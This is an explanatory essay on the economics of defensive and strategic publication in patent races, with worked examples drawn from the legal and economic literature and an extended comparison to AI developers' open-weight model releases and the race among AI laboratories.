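# Open-weight model releases as defensive publication in the AI race

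## What is defensive publication, and what is an open-weight release?

Defensive publication means publishing a technical result so that no one, including the publisher, can patent it. Companies have done this for decades, and IBM ran a disclosure bulletin for the purpose. In an open-weight release, a newer practice, an AI developer posts a model's trained parameters for anyone to download. In both cases, a firm gives away something it spent money to make, which can reduce what a competitor expects to earn. Economists and legal scholars have worked out in some detail when defensive publication benefits a firm. It is much less clear whether their reasoning applies to AI models. If it does, it would be relevant to how fast the leading laboratories build more capable systems.

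### Patent races and prior art

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description of how it works. In a patent race, firms spend on research, and the first to reach a patentable invention gets that right and the extra profit it brings. The losers cannot recover their research spending and may be shut out of the market. *Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) gives the example of Amgen and Genetics Institute, which competed over erythropoietin, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Each company patented its own production technique and sued the other. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Amgen's patent and struck down Genetics Institute's, which in effect gave Amgen the American market.

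A firm deciding whether to enter such a race weighs its expected profit, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus the cost of the research. A 40% chance at a $500 million prize is worth $200 million before costs. A publication by someone else can lower the expected profit by shrinking either the prize or the firm's chance of winning it.

The reason is that patent offices compare the claimed invention with the prior art, meaning everything publicly known before the application. Under the current US statute (govinfo, *Conditions for patentability; novelty*), an inventor cannot patent something that a printed publication described, or that was "otherwise available to the public", before the filing date. This novelty requirement is fairly easy to satisfy. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) explains that an application fails for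 lack of novelty only if a single earlier source disclosed every element of the invention, in enough detail for a skilled practitioner to carry it out. A firm that knew that much would usually file for the patent itself.

Under the second requirement, non-obviousness, publishing even a partial result can prevent a rival from getting a patent. An invention has to go beyond what a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found obvious in light of the prior art, and an examiner may combine several sources to show that it does not. In Parchomovsky's example, two firms are working on a computer chip. Firm A's design runs 10% faster than the best existing chip, which would ordinarily earn it a patent. Firm B's design is only 5% faster, too little to patent, but if B publishes it, A's chip may no longer be enough of an improvement on what is publicly known.

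The example simplifies the law somewhat. The legal test concerns the inventive step and has no threshold for speed, so if A reached its 10% by an entirely different method, B's publication might not block A's patent. A publication can also force an applicant to narrow the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent owner controls, without defeating the application. The applicant then gets a less valuable patent.

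The tactic is practical because a firm can be ready to publish well before anyone is ready to file for a patent. Parchomovsky notes that a firm needs a working invention, or at least a full description of one, before it can patent, whereas theoretical results or minor improvements may be enough to change the prior art.

Both articles describe American law as it stood in 2000, when priority went to the first firm to invent. The first inventor had considerable protection against a competitor's later publication, and Lichtman and colleagues concluded that a trailing firm could seldom use the tactic. Congress has since amended the statute, which MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, so that novelty depends on the filing date. The change took effect on March 16, 2013. Parchomovsky had predicted that such a switch would lengthen the period in which a publication can block a patent. On this point, at least,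 current law favors the publisher more than the earlier law did.

### Publishing to block, and publishing for other reasons

Defensive publication means publishing a result so that it becomes prior art and no one can patent it. In the United States, though, the publisher can still file for a patent within a year, a grace period that most other countries don't allow. A firm may just want to keep using its own technique without paying for a patent or risking that someone else will patent it and demand a license fee.

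Defensive publication is one form of strategic disclosure, which means revealing research results to change what rivals do or earn. A firm that still hopes to win the patent might publish some of its findings because they could persuade a competitor to drop out of the race. The leader (the firm closest to winning) and the laggard (a firm behind it) have different reasons for publishing.

Companies often publish for reasons other than blocking rivals' patents. *The field factor*, a 2026 paper on scientific publishing by industry, lists several that researchers have documented: attracting and keeping scientists, gaining access to outside knowledge, and building a reputation with customers and the public. Software companies also release code in the hope that outsiders will improve it. Parchomovsky suggests that blocking explains why commercial firms so routinely publish in journals, but given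 these other motives, the volume of publishing is weak evidence for that view. A better test is whether a publication would still have been worth making if the firm had no rivals. A paper that helps recruit scientists would be, while one meant only to stop a rival's patent would not.

The same test applies to AI models but is harder to run, because a single release can bring in users, recruits and outside improvements while also undercutting a competitor.

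### What a developer gives away when it releases weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these dials until the model can predict and generate text, and their final settings store much of what it has learned. Anyone who has a file of the weights and sufficient hardware can run the model.

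The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access. Customers send text through an app or an API (an interface that lets one company's software call another's) and receive the output. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file publicly, so others can run it privately, modify it with their own data, or host it and sell access to third parties. Openness varies by degree. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale with documentation and customization tools for closed models at one end and downloadable weights at the other. Modification is common. The paper cites an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of one family of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen.

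An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and much of the training method, so users can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. This is why the computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that "open weight" and "open source" are not the same. The developer may also keep legal rights over the file, whereas a defensive publication aims to leave the result free of patents. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a license with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, though evidently not all, use the model for free.

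The model file is free, but running it still costs money. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models are closed, writes that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". That compute can be considerable. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 816 gigabytes of memory, and Meta's recommended desktop setup is two high-end Macs with 512 gigabytes each. Amazon (2026) reported that its own open-weight model, Ergo, cost an average of $1.41 per task in the company's internal software engineering test. An open release removes the developer's power to charge for access as the sole supplier.

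That power is worth a lot of money. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a public prospectus for a stock market listing. The company took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the filing by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. About $13.1 billion came from customers who pay by usage, and $3.2 billion from subscriptions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of revenue as resellers through their cloud services. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and, going by press reports, $16.8 billion in the third, according to Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

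These sums play the role of the patent in a patent race. They depend on keeping the weights private and staying ahead of the best free model (the most capable open-weight model buyers could use instead), rather than on a grant from a patent office.

Developers can still earn some income from models whose weights they release. Alibaba charges customers for running its Qwen models on its cloud service, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access to its Kimi models. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a company in that position use hardware that other firms have already paid for.

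As of early December 2026, developers releasing weights include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, Mistral in France, and Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States. OpenAI and Google offer some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed, and Meta now also keeps a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed.

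### Profit, investment and racing

If an open-weight release resembles a defensive publication, it should affect the leader's expected profit and its investment in its next model. This raises the questions of whether the release lowers that profit and, if so, whether the leader then invests less or more.

These are separate questions for a leading AI lab. A smaller prize may reduce the effort of a firm that has nothing to sell until it wins, but a leading lab already has a model on the market, and a free model competes with that one as well as with its successor. The decision to train the successor depends on the upgrade gain, which is the extra revenue the lab earns by replacing its current model with a better one, before subtracting the cost of training.

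An open-weight release that lowers a leading lab's profit can either strengthen or weaken its incentive to train a better model, as some invented figures show. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $14 billion from a better one that costs $3 billion to train. The upgrade would add $4 billion, so training is worthwhile. A rival then releases a free model about as good as the current one. The lab's revenue from its current model falls to $2 billion, and the better model would now earn only $9 billion. The lab earns much less either way, but the gain from upgrading has risen to $7 billion, so it has more reason to train. Now suppose instead that most buyers find the free model good enough, so the better model would earn just $4 billion. The gain is then $2 billion, less than the cost of training, and the lab should not train it. The effect on the incentive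 to train depends on which model's revenue the release reduces more.

Which case is closer to reality depends partly on how good the free models are, and Amazon's comparison is mixed evidence. On Amazon's internal software test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks. The previous generation of closed models did worse (55% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 41% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8), and the current generation did much better (81% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Claude Opus 5.5). Those results look like the first case, in which the free model mainly threatens the older product. But on the public coding benchmark DeepSWE, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model in the comparison. Amazon was testing its own product, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to what customers will pay.

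The second question also requires a definition of racing that outsiders can check. Racing means spending more on frontier models, the most capable of their time, or releasing them sooner, because of what rivals have done or may do. Its signs, all imperfect, are spending on research and computing, the number and size of training runs, and release dates. Spending is the easiest to find in company accounts, but it also rises when a lab expects more customers. Williams attributes Anthropic's commitment to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing to the growth the company expects, but the commitment may also be a response to competitors. Closed labs rarely disclose the size of their training runs. Release dates are public, but one model can have two. Meta introduced Muse Spark through its apps and an API in April 2026, and posted the weights of an open version in October.

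## Why would a firm that is behind in a research race publish its results?

A firm that falls behind in a patent race can spend more to catch up, or it can drop out. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny lead can be enough to keep a rival out, even when the rival would have some chance of winning. Competition can still be vigorous if the follower has a way to leapfrog the leader. The follower can also publish its findings to stop the leader from getting the patent, or to put the patent further out of everyone's reach and gain time to catch up.

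### Making sure that no one wins

Parchomovsky argues that a firm about to lose a race may do better by publishing its results to prevent anyone from getting the patent. The laggard would need a license to sell the product if the leader patented it, but without a patent both firms can sell it, and the laggard earns a share of a smaller total profit. A firm may expect to lose because its rival started earlier, has better researchers or can raise money more cheaply, or because it has committed its own money to other projects. Publishing may also let the laggard patent improvements on its findings later.

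Parchomovsky illustrates the argument with a dice game between two firms. Each pays $1 to roll a die that has a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three, and can then pay another $1 for a second roll. A firm's total represents its progress beyond the prior art. A patent requires a total of at least 6, so a firm needs two 4s. The firm that gets the patent earns $20 and the other earns nothing. If both qualify, each has an even chance of getting it.

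A trailing firm can sometimes stop the leader from getting a patent by publishing its results, which raises the prior art by the firm's own research total. Suppose the leader has a total of 8 and the trailing firm has 5. If the trailing firm publishes, the leader is only 3 ahead of what is publicly known and can't get the patent. The firms then share the market and earn $8 each. A trailing firm with a total of 2 can't do this, because the leader would still be 6 ahead, which is enough to get the patent.

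A firm that starts with a 1 should quit if it can't publish, since it can no longer reach 6. If it can publish, it should stay in when its rival has rolled a 4. The firm then has a one-in-two chance of rolling a 4 and having something worth publishing, and the rival has the same chance of rolling a second 4 and having a patent worth blocking. Both happen a quarter of the time, so the firm is paying $1 for a one-in-four chance of $8, which is worth $2 on average.

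Parchomovsky gives results for a second version of the game, in which one firm is stronger and its die has a two-thirds chance of coming up 4.

| | Without publication | With publication |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a firm gets the patent | 58% | 25% |
| Chance that a publication blocks the patent | 0% | 33% |
| Total research spending | $3.17 | $3.67 |
| Weaker firm's expected profit | $2.39 | $2.50 |
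| Stronger firm's expected profit | $6.11 | $4.16 |

The stronger firm loses almost a third of its expected profit, while the weaker firm gains only 11 cents. The gain is small partly because the stronger firm can also publish in games where it falls behind. When the firms are equally strong, the option to publish lowers each firm's expected profit from about $2.88 to $2.13. So publishing can help a firm that is already behind, even though firms deciding whether to enter the race would prefer that neither could publish.

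Research spending rises in both versions of the game, because some firms that would have quit stay in to block their rival. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a smaller prize always means less research. The leader's response is harder to predict. Parchomovsky suggests that the leader might spend more, to finish before anyone can publish, or less, because the patent is no longer as good a bet. The game is of little help here, because a firm can buy only one or two rolls.

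The results also depend on the $8. Parchomovsky acknowledges that anyone can use a published finding, so the two firms may have to share the market with others. In the version with equal firms, a laggard that has rolled a 1 against a 4 should pay for a second roll only if its share of the open market would be worth more than $4, and new competitors could push the share below that.

### What the laggard gives up

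In the dice game, a firm publishes only when the rolling is over and it can no longer win, so it gives up nothing by publishing. A real firm that is behind usually has to publish earlier, while it might still win, because the leader can apply for a patent as soon as its invention is ready. Because research is secret, a firm may also be wrong about how far ahead its rival is, or even about whether they are after the same invention.

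Lichtman and colleagues built a model in which publishing has this cost. The race has two stages of research, and between them a firm that failed at the first stage can publish what it has, without knowing how its rival did. Publishing opens part of the market to everyone and leaves a less valuable patent to compete for. Let *x* be the value of the full patent, *αx* its value after the publication, *v* the laggard's profit in the newly opened part of the market, and *p* its chance of winning from behind. Publishing earns the laggard *v* but reduces the patent it might still win by (1 − *α*)*x*. In the case where both firms would go on to the second stage, publishing therefore pays if

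*v* > *p*(1 − *α*)*x*.

For example, suppose the patent is worth $100 million without a publication and $40 million with one, and the laggard would earn $10 million in the part of the market that publishing opened. Publishing lowers the patent's value by $60 million, so it pays only if the laggard's chance of winning is below one in six. If competition cut the $10 million to $3 million, the chance would have to be below one in 20. Lichtman and colleagues expect these earnings, *v*, to be small in most cases, because the laggard would have no patent in the open part of the market and would have shown everyone how to compete there.

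This condition is much stricter than Parchomovsky's, under which a firm will publish whenever it thinks a competitor is likely to get the patent first. A firm with a 30% chance of winning expects to lose, but in this example it should keep its results secret and continue its research. Lichtman and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least when publication would permanently reduce the value of the patent.

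Legal scholars also disagreed about whether the tactic would work legally. Rebecca Eisenberg replied to Parchomovsky in the same law review four months later with *The Promise and Perils of Strategic Publication to Create Prior Art* (2000). Lichtman and colleagues cite her paper on how the prior art rules apply to a laggard's disclosures and on the statutory invention registration, a document that a firm could file with the US patent office. The registration counted as prior art from its filing date, even if the public saw it only later.

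An ordinary publication alerts the leader and may help it, and the registration addressed this weakness. But Lichtman and colleagues report that firms rarely used the registration, probably because a document that was still secret did not count as prior art under European law. Congress has since abolished it, so a laggard today has to rely mainly on publishing openly.

Under the first-to-invent rule of the time, a firm that was behind in its research could block the leader by publishing, but had less reason to because it might still win. A firm that had finished the invention but lost priority to an earlier inventor had a strong reason to publish, but the earlier inventor then had a year to file and could use the publication to finish its application.

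The law firm Finnegan explains that, since the switch to a first-to-file system, an applicant can no longer use its earlier inventive work to take priority over an application that someone else filed first. A firm that finishes first can therefore usually apply for the patent and no longer needs to publish out of spite. Only firms whose research is incomplete still have a reason to publish, and the condition above still matters for them. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) finds that after the change, companies published more in the technologies where they lagged, which fits the idea that the new law made blocking easier.

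Publishing an incomplete result can also backfire. Courts treat other firms' failure to make an invention as evidence that it wasn't obvious, and Lichtman and colleagues point out that a laggard that publishes and then keeps struggling may supply that evidence. If it waits and copies the leader instead, courts may count the copying in the leader's favor too. Parchomovsky argues that hindsight helps the publisher. People who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, so a judge who has seen the finished invention may think the last step from the publication was easy. That is plausible, but Parchomovsky notes that nobody had tested it on decisions about obviousness. A firm considering publication can't be sure which effect will be larger.

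### Publishing to prolong the race

A firm that publishes may still be pursuing the patent, as Eisenberg notes in *Genomics in the public domain* (2000). *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) explains why such a firm might publish. Firms disclose a large amount of information to the patent office, and the usual explanation is that they are defensively disclosing what they don't intend to patent. Baker and Mezzetti point out that disclosure also raises the quality an invention needs to qualify for a patent. Suppose a patent requires a 10% improvement on the prior art. If a firm publishes a design that is 3% better than the best existing one, the winning invention now has to be about 13% better than the old design, which means more work for every firm, including the one that published.

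That can suit a laggard. In an earlier working paper, *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (2000), Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti observe that a longer race gives a trailing firm a better chance to catch up. (It also raises costs for the leader's rivals, which is one reason a leader might publish.)

*Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) analyzes a race in which firms move toward a patentable invention one advance at a time and can publish findings along the way. Bar finds that a firm publishes when it is behind and its rival is close to winning. Publication raises the standard for a patent, so both firms have further to go. This prolongs the race and gives the follower a chance to catch up.

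A simpler race than Bar's, with invented numbers, shows how a firm can gain from a setback that it shares equally with its rival. Suppose the leader needs one more step to qualify for the patent, the laggard needs two, and the two firms are equally likely to take each step. The laggard wins only if it takes both of the next two steps, so its chance of winning is 1/4. The race lasts 1.5 steps on average.

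Now the laggard publishes one step's worth of findings that the leader already had. The prior art moves forward by one step, so the leader needs two more steps and the laggard needs three. Someone will win within four steps, and the laggard wins if at least three of those four would be its own. That is true of 5 of the 16 possible sequences, so its chance has risen from 4/16 to 5/16. The average number of steps left has more than doubled, to 3.125. The laggard is still one step behind, but in a longer race there is more time for luck to reverse a one-step lead.

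The same publication helps the laggard less earlier in the race. If the leader needs two more steps to win and the laggard needs three, publishing raises those numbers to three and four. The laggard's chance of winning rises only from 5/16 to 11/32, half the previous gain, and the race becomes about 1.7 steps longer. A laggard with a limited stock of publishable findings therefore does better by holding them until the leader is close to winning, as the firms in Bar's model do.

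The laggard also has to pay for the longer race. If the patent is worth $500 million, an extra 1/16 chance of winning is worth about $31 million. Publishing adds 1.625 steps on average, so if both firms stay in to the end, publishing is profitable only when each step costs the laggard less than about $19 million. In the earlier position, the limit is about $9 million.

Delay matters even if research is free. Bar finds that more patient firms are more likely to publish. In the example, a laggard can win after two steps if it doesn't publish, but has to wait for three or four if it does. Suppose each step takes a year and the firm values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. Publishing raises the present value of its chance at the patent from about $113 million to $130 million. If the firm values next year's dollar at 80 cents, publishing lowers the present value from $80 million to about $70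 million. Publishing breaks even when the firm values next year's dollar at about 87 cents.

Bar also finds that firms are more likely to publish when they have a higher probability of success. When progress is fast, a firm can make up the lost ground sooner. In the example, suppose there is only a 50% chance each year that one of the firms completes a step. The extra steps then take longer, and the firm would have to value next year's dollar at about 93 cents or more for publishing to be worthwhile.

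### Which laggards gain from a longer race?

So far the example has assumed that the firms are equally good at research. Bar finds further reasons to publish when firms differ. A firm may still be earning profits from a previous patent and want to delay its replacement, and a strong firm can raise its probability of winning by publishing.

The second effect can be large. Suppose again that the leader needs one step and the laggard two, but that the laggard is the better research firm and has a two-thirds chance of taking each step. Publishing raises its chance of winning from 44% to 59%, making it the favorite even though it is still behind. If the laggard has only a one-third chance of taking each step, its chance of winning is 1/9 whether it publishes or not. If it is weaker still, publishing makes it less likely to win, because a longer race gives the better firm more opportunities to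 use its advantage.

In the step example, publishing suits a capable firm that has been unlucky, because the patent keeps its full value and is only further away. This is almost the reverse of Lichtman and colleagues' model, where publishing makes the patent less valuable. A firm with a good chance of winning then has more to lose, so publishing makes sense only for a laggard with little chance of overtaking. A weak firm that wants to publish has to hope for a share of an open market, as in Parchomovsky's game.

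A publication can also help the leader with its research. In the step example, the laggard reveals only what the leader already knows, but two firms working on the same problem may have solved different parts of it. *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce 2007) models this trade-off, in which a disclosure reduces the rival's chance of getting a patent but also makes the rival's research cheaper. Suppose the publication in the step example teaches the leader enough to save it one step. The leader then needs one step again while the laggard needs three, and the laggard's chance of winning falls from 1/4 to 1/8. The laggard is therefore safest publishing findings that the leader has already made.

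The models differ on how publishing affects research spending. In Parchomovsky's game, spending rises because laggards stay in the race. Bar finds that when firms choose both how much to publish and how intensively to do research, they publish partly instead of spending more on research. Both results could hold in the same race, since firms might spend less per year but for more years. In the step example with equal firms, publishing makes the race slightly more than twice as long, so total spending would fall only if the firms cut their spending per step by more than half. In either case, the invention arrives later unless the publication speeds up the research itself.

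### Selling a promise not to publish

Publishing often costs the leader more than it gains the laggard, so both can benefit if the laggard agrees not to publish in return for money or a cheap license to the eventual patent. In Parchomovsky's dice game, the patent is worth $20 to its owner, while a publication leaves the two firms with $16 between them. If they had equal bargaining power, the laggard would get $10, which is the $8 it could have earned by publishing plus half of the $4 that the deal saves.

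In the game with unequal firms, allowing such deals raises the weaker firm's expected profit from $2.50 to $3.17 and the stronger firm's from $4.16 to $4.84. The weaker firm gains more from threatening to publish than from publishing. The stronger firm also does better with a deal than if the weaker firm publishes, but it is still worse off than if publishing were impossible.

Parchomovsky doubts that firms would make many of these deals. Companies keep their research secret, so a leader would struggle to tell a real threat from a bluff, and paying one competitor could attract others. Parchomovsky also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that unpatented information is hard to sell because buyers want to see it before paying, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay.

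Lichtman and colleagues reply that Arrow's problem mostly doesn't apply here. A laggard that is ready to publish can bring the finished article to the meeting. If the talks fail, it publishes as planned, and if they succeed, it withholds the article. This answer works only for a laggard that really would publish. A firm with a decent chance of winning might be bluffing, because publishing would damage a patent it still hopes to get. To be paid for not publishing, the laggard has to convince the leader that the laggard's own chance of winning is poor.

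Lichtman and colleagues still think these deals are unlikely, for several reasons. The firms may disagree about how much harm the article would do or how to split the savings. If there are several laggards, each may wait for another to bargain. The leader can drag out the talks while it finishes its invention. An agreement between competitors may also violate antitrust law. The leader may even prefer to let the laggard publish, if paying it off would draw new firms into the race hoping to be paid too.

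If firms reach such a deal, the public loses the early disclosure and has to wait for the patent system to reveal the invention. Lichtman and colleagues expect that research would also slow, because the leader and the laggard would in effect be colluding.

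## Why would a firm that is ahead publish its results?

A firm that is ahead may publish to persuade a rival to quit, spend less or wait. It has this reason to publish when it hasn't finished its research and so can't file for the patent yet. But publishing also seems riskier for a leader than for a laggard, because the leader has more to lose if the patent becomes narrower or harder to get, and its rivals may learn something useful.

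### Making a rival quit

A firm can make a rival quit by shrinking the prize. In an example from Lichtman and colleagues, with their figures put in dollars, a patent is worth $100 million and each firm must spend another $35 million to stay in the race. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the laggard 40%. The leader's expected profit is therefore $25 million and the laggard's is $5 million, so both continue.

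The leader then publishes some of its findings. This lowers the patent's value to $70 million, because part of the invention may no longer qualify. The laggard also learns from the findings, which raises its chance of winning to 45%. But 45% of $70 million is $31.5 million, less than the cost of continuing, so the laggard quits. The leader is then certain to win the smaller patent, and its expected profit rises to $35 million.

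The plan could easily have failed. If the publication had raised the laggard's chance above 50%, the laggard would have stayed and the leader would have had no expected profit. A larger prize would also have kept the laggard in. If the patent had been worth $200 million before the publication and $140 million after it, a 45% chance would have been worth $63 million. Shrinking the prize works best on a rival that is barely willing to continue. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) uses a different model and also finds that very strong rewards for winning can discourage disclosure.

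A leader can also make an overly optimistic rival quit by proving how far ahead it is. In another example from Lichtman and colleagues, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning but believes it has 60%. The leader's publication corrects this mistake, but it also raises the laggard's true chance to 30% and reduces the value of the patent from $100 million to $85 million. The laggard now expects $25.5 million from a race that would cost it $35 million, so it quits. The leader's expected profit rises from $45 million to $50 million.

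Lichtman and colleagues give a general condition for the case in which publishing does drive the laggard out. As in their condition for laggards, *x* is the value of the full patent and *v* is the publisher's profit in the newly opened part of the market. The patent is worth *βx* after publication, and the leader's chance of winning is *p*ₐ if the laggard stays and *p*₀ if it quits. Publishing pays if

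*v* + *p*₀*βx* > *p*ₐ*x*.

If the leader earns nothing in the open part of the market and is certain to win once it is alone, the condition is that *β* exceeds *p*ₐ. A leader with a 60% chance of winning can then give up as much as 40% of the patent's value, but one with a 95% chance can give up only 5%, because a leader that is far ahead has little to gain from driving out its rival.

Such a leader might do better to demonstrate its technology to the rival in private. Lichtman and colleagues point out that this can prove the leader's position just as well, with less risk of creating prior art. It works only if the leader knows who its rivals are. If the aim is to shrink the prize, the leader has to publish, because a private contract would need to specify how much research the rival could still do, and the leader would struggle to check compliance.

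Once the rival drops out, the leader can slow its research to the pace it prefers. Lichtman and colleagues expect the leader to apply for a patent later than it would have if the rival had stayed. The public gets some of the findings early but waits longer for the finished invention.

### Tempting a rival to wait

A leader can gain from publishing even if its rival stays in the market. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky (2012) argue in *Some like it free* that innovators may give technology away so that rivals will wait and imitate it instead of developing their own versions at the same time.

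In one model, a firm can develop a technology faster only by spending more. The follower either works in parallel with the leader or waits for the leader to finish and then imitates. The more the leader reveals, the less imitation costs. Suppose the follower would earn $20 million by developing its own version now and $15 million by waiting. If the leader reveals enough to cut the cost of imitation by $6 million, waiting becomes more profitable, and the leader has the market to itself for a while. Revealing more than that would make the eventual imitator a stronger competitor.

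When its rival waits, the leader also takes longer to reach the market because it is under less pressure to hurry. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky find that the follower may arrive earlier or later than it would have by working in parallel with the leader. A very generous disclosure can even hurt the follower, because it slows the leader whose product the follower is waiting to copy.

They cite Intel as an example. Before the Pentium, Intel shared its chip designs, and its rival AMD waited and imitated them. Intel later refused to share, AMD began developing chips in parallel, and, in their account, Intel's profits suffered. The example fits the model, but a single before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of disclosure from other changes in the chip business.

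### Choosing how much to reveal

A firm can often reveal part of what it knows and keep the rest secret. *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (Anton and Yao, 2003) studies an innovator with a new product and a patent that a court may strike down. Only the innovator knows how cheaply it can make the product. It discloses a production method that may be more expensive than its best one. If the court strikes down the patent, a rival can use the disclosed method to compete.

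Disclosing a cheaper method helps the innovator by showing its rival that the innovator has low costs, so the rival plans to produce less. But disclosure also lowers the rival's own costs, so it can profitably produce more. Anton and Yao find that the innovator reveals exactly half of its cost advantage, measured from the highest cost it could have had. If that highest cost is $100 per unit and the innovator's true cost is $60, it reveals a method that costs $80. The rival can work out that the true cost is $60 but can't match it.

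The innovator has no reason to change this amount. If it revealed a $79 method, the rival's costs would be $1 lower, but the rival would also take the innovator's costs to be $2 lower, at $58. In the model, these effects cancel out. The patent's chance of surviving doesn't change how much the innovator discloses, because the disclosure affects competition only if the patent falls. In the model, firms choose how much to produce, and a firm produces less when it faces a strong competitor. If firms compete by setting prices instead, Anton and Yao find that innovators reveal as little as they can.

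In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) consider a new manufacturing process that a rival can copy at the risk of paying damages. They find that the innovator's best strategy depends on the size of the improvement. The innovator patents a small improvement and reveals all of it, because copying it isn't worth the legal risk to the rival. It patents a medium-sized improvement but reveals only part of it. The rival copies that part, and the damages it expects to pay act as a kind of license fee. If legal protection is weak, the innovator keeps most of a large improvement secret and doesn't patent it.

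In this model, when protection is weak, disclosure never drives the rival out of the market, however large the improvement. If a small disclosure were enough to make the rival leave, innovators with much smaller improvements could make the same disclosure, so the rival would have no reason to believe that the improvement was large. To be convincing, the innovator has to reveal so much that the rival can profitably stay. This is a serious objection to the idea that leaders can gain a monopoly by publishing. The objection is weaker when a firm can prove what its technology does without revealing how it works.

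Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have used disclosure to show its strength. Between 1913 and 1915, the company let journalists write in detail about its new moving assembly line, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. The articles left out some of what a competitor would have needed to know, but they made clear that Ford could build cars very cheaply.

### When disclosure helps the rival instead

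*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) examines when the deterrent effect of disclosing results outweighs the help it gives a rival. A later version with the same title (Gill, 2008) applies the analysis to a contest over a patent.

In the 2004 model, the leader has finished its research but still has to pay to develop a product. It knows how good its result is, and decides whether to develop the product and whether to disclose the result. The follower sees any disclosure but can't see whether the leader has gone on to development. It then gets its own research result. If the leader has disclosed a better one, the follower can close part of the gap before deciding whether to pay for development. The share of the gap it closes is called the spillover.

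The follower treats disclosure as a sign of commitment because disclosing costs a little, and a leader about to abandon the project would gain nothing by it. Gill suggests Boeing's 7E7 airliner as a possible example. In January 2003, Boeing said that giving the plane a development name signaled its commitment to building it, and the company released technical details as the work went on. The signal would be weaker if firms also published abandoned work to attract scientists or build a reputation, because a rival could no longer infer from disclosure that the project was continuing.

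An invented example shows how the size of the spillover matters. Suppose each firm's result is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and its finished product is worth somewhere between that value, in millions of dollars, and $100 million. A result of 80 leads to a product worth $90 million on average. Development costs $60 million. If both firms launch products, each earns only 80% of what it would have earned alone. A follower that expects no competition needs a result of at least 20 to break even. If it knows that the leader is continuing, it needs at least 50.

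Suppose the leader has a result of 80 and the follower has 30. If the spillover is one-quarter, every leader that continues will disclose, so the follower takes silence to mean that the leader has quit. If the leader stayed silent, the follower would therefore continue with its result of 30. If the leader discloses, the follower's result rises to 42.5, but the follower also learns that it now needs 50 to continue, so it quits.

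If the spillover is one-half, leaders with the best results keep them secret, because disclosure would lead the follower to continue rather than quit, as it would if the spillover were one-quarter. The follower then can't tell whether a silent leader has quit or has an excellent result. In this example the two are equally likely, and the follower needs a result of at least 33 to continue, so with 30 it would quit. Disclosure would raise its result from 30 to 55, enough to continue even against a committed leader.

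The leader has to decide without knowing the follower's result, so it compares its chances of facing a competitor.

| Leader with a result of 80 | Spillover of one-quarter | Spillover of one-half |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing a competitor if it stays silent | 80% | 67% |
| Chance of facing a competitor if it discloses | 60% | 80% |
| Expected profit if it stays silent | $15.6 million | $18.0 million |
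| Expected profit if it discloses | $19.2 million | $15.6 million |

In both cases, a leader with a result below 33 abandons the project and discloses nothing. With the smaller spillover, the leader discloses any better result, but with the larger one, it discloses only results between 33 and 67 and keeps better ones secret. A better result leaves a wider gap for the follower to close, so disclosing it helps the follower more. Disclosing a result below 50 is safe whatever the spillover, because it can't lift a follower to the 50 it needs. Gill finds the same pattern whenever competition between the products is fairly weak and development costs are moderate. As the spillover grows, the leader keeps more of its good results secret.

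The option to disclose can also keep a leader in the race. When the spillover is one-half, a leader with a result of 35 would expect to earn $58.5 million before costs if it stayed silent, less than the $60 million it has to spend. If it disclosed, it would expect $60.75 million.

Strong product competition can make disclosure unnecessary. Suppose development costs $30 million and each firm would keep only 40% of its product's value if both launched. A follower that expects the leader to continue needs a result of at least 50, so it quits half the time. Even a leader with a result of 0 would then expect to earn $35 million, which is more than the development cost, so it would continue. The follower therefore assumes that a silent leader is continuing. Disclosure wouldn't make the leader look more committed, but it might help the follower, so the leader keeps its results secret. Gill finds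 other possible outcomes but considers this the reasonable one.

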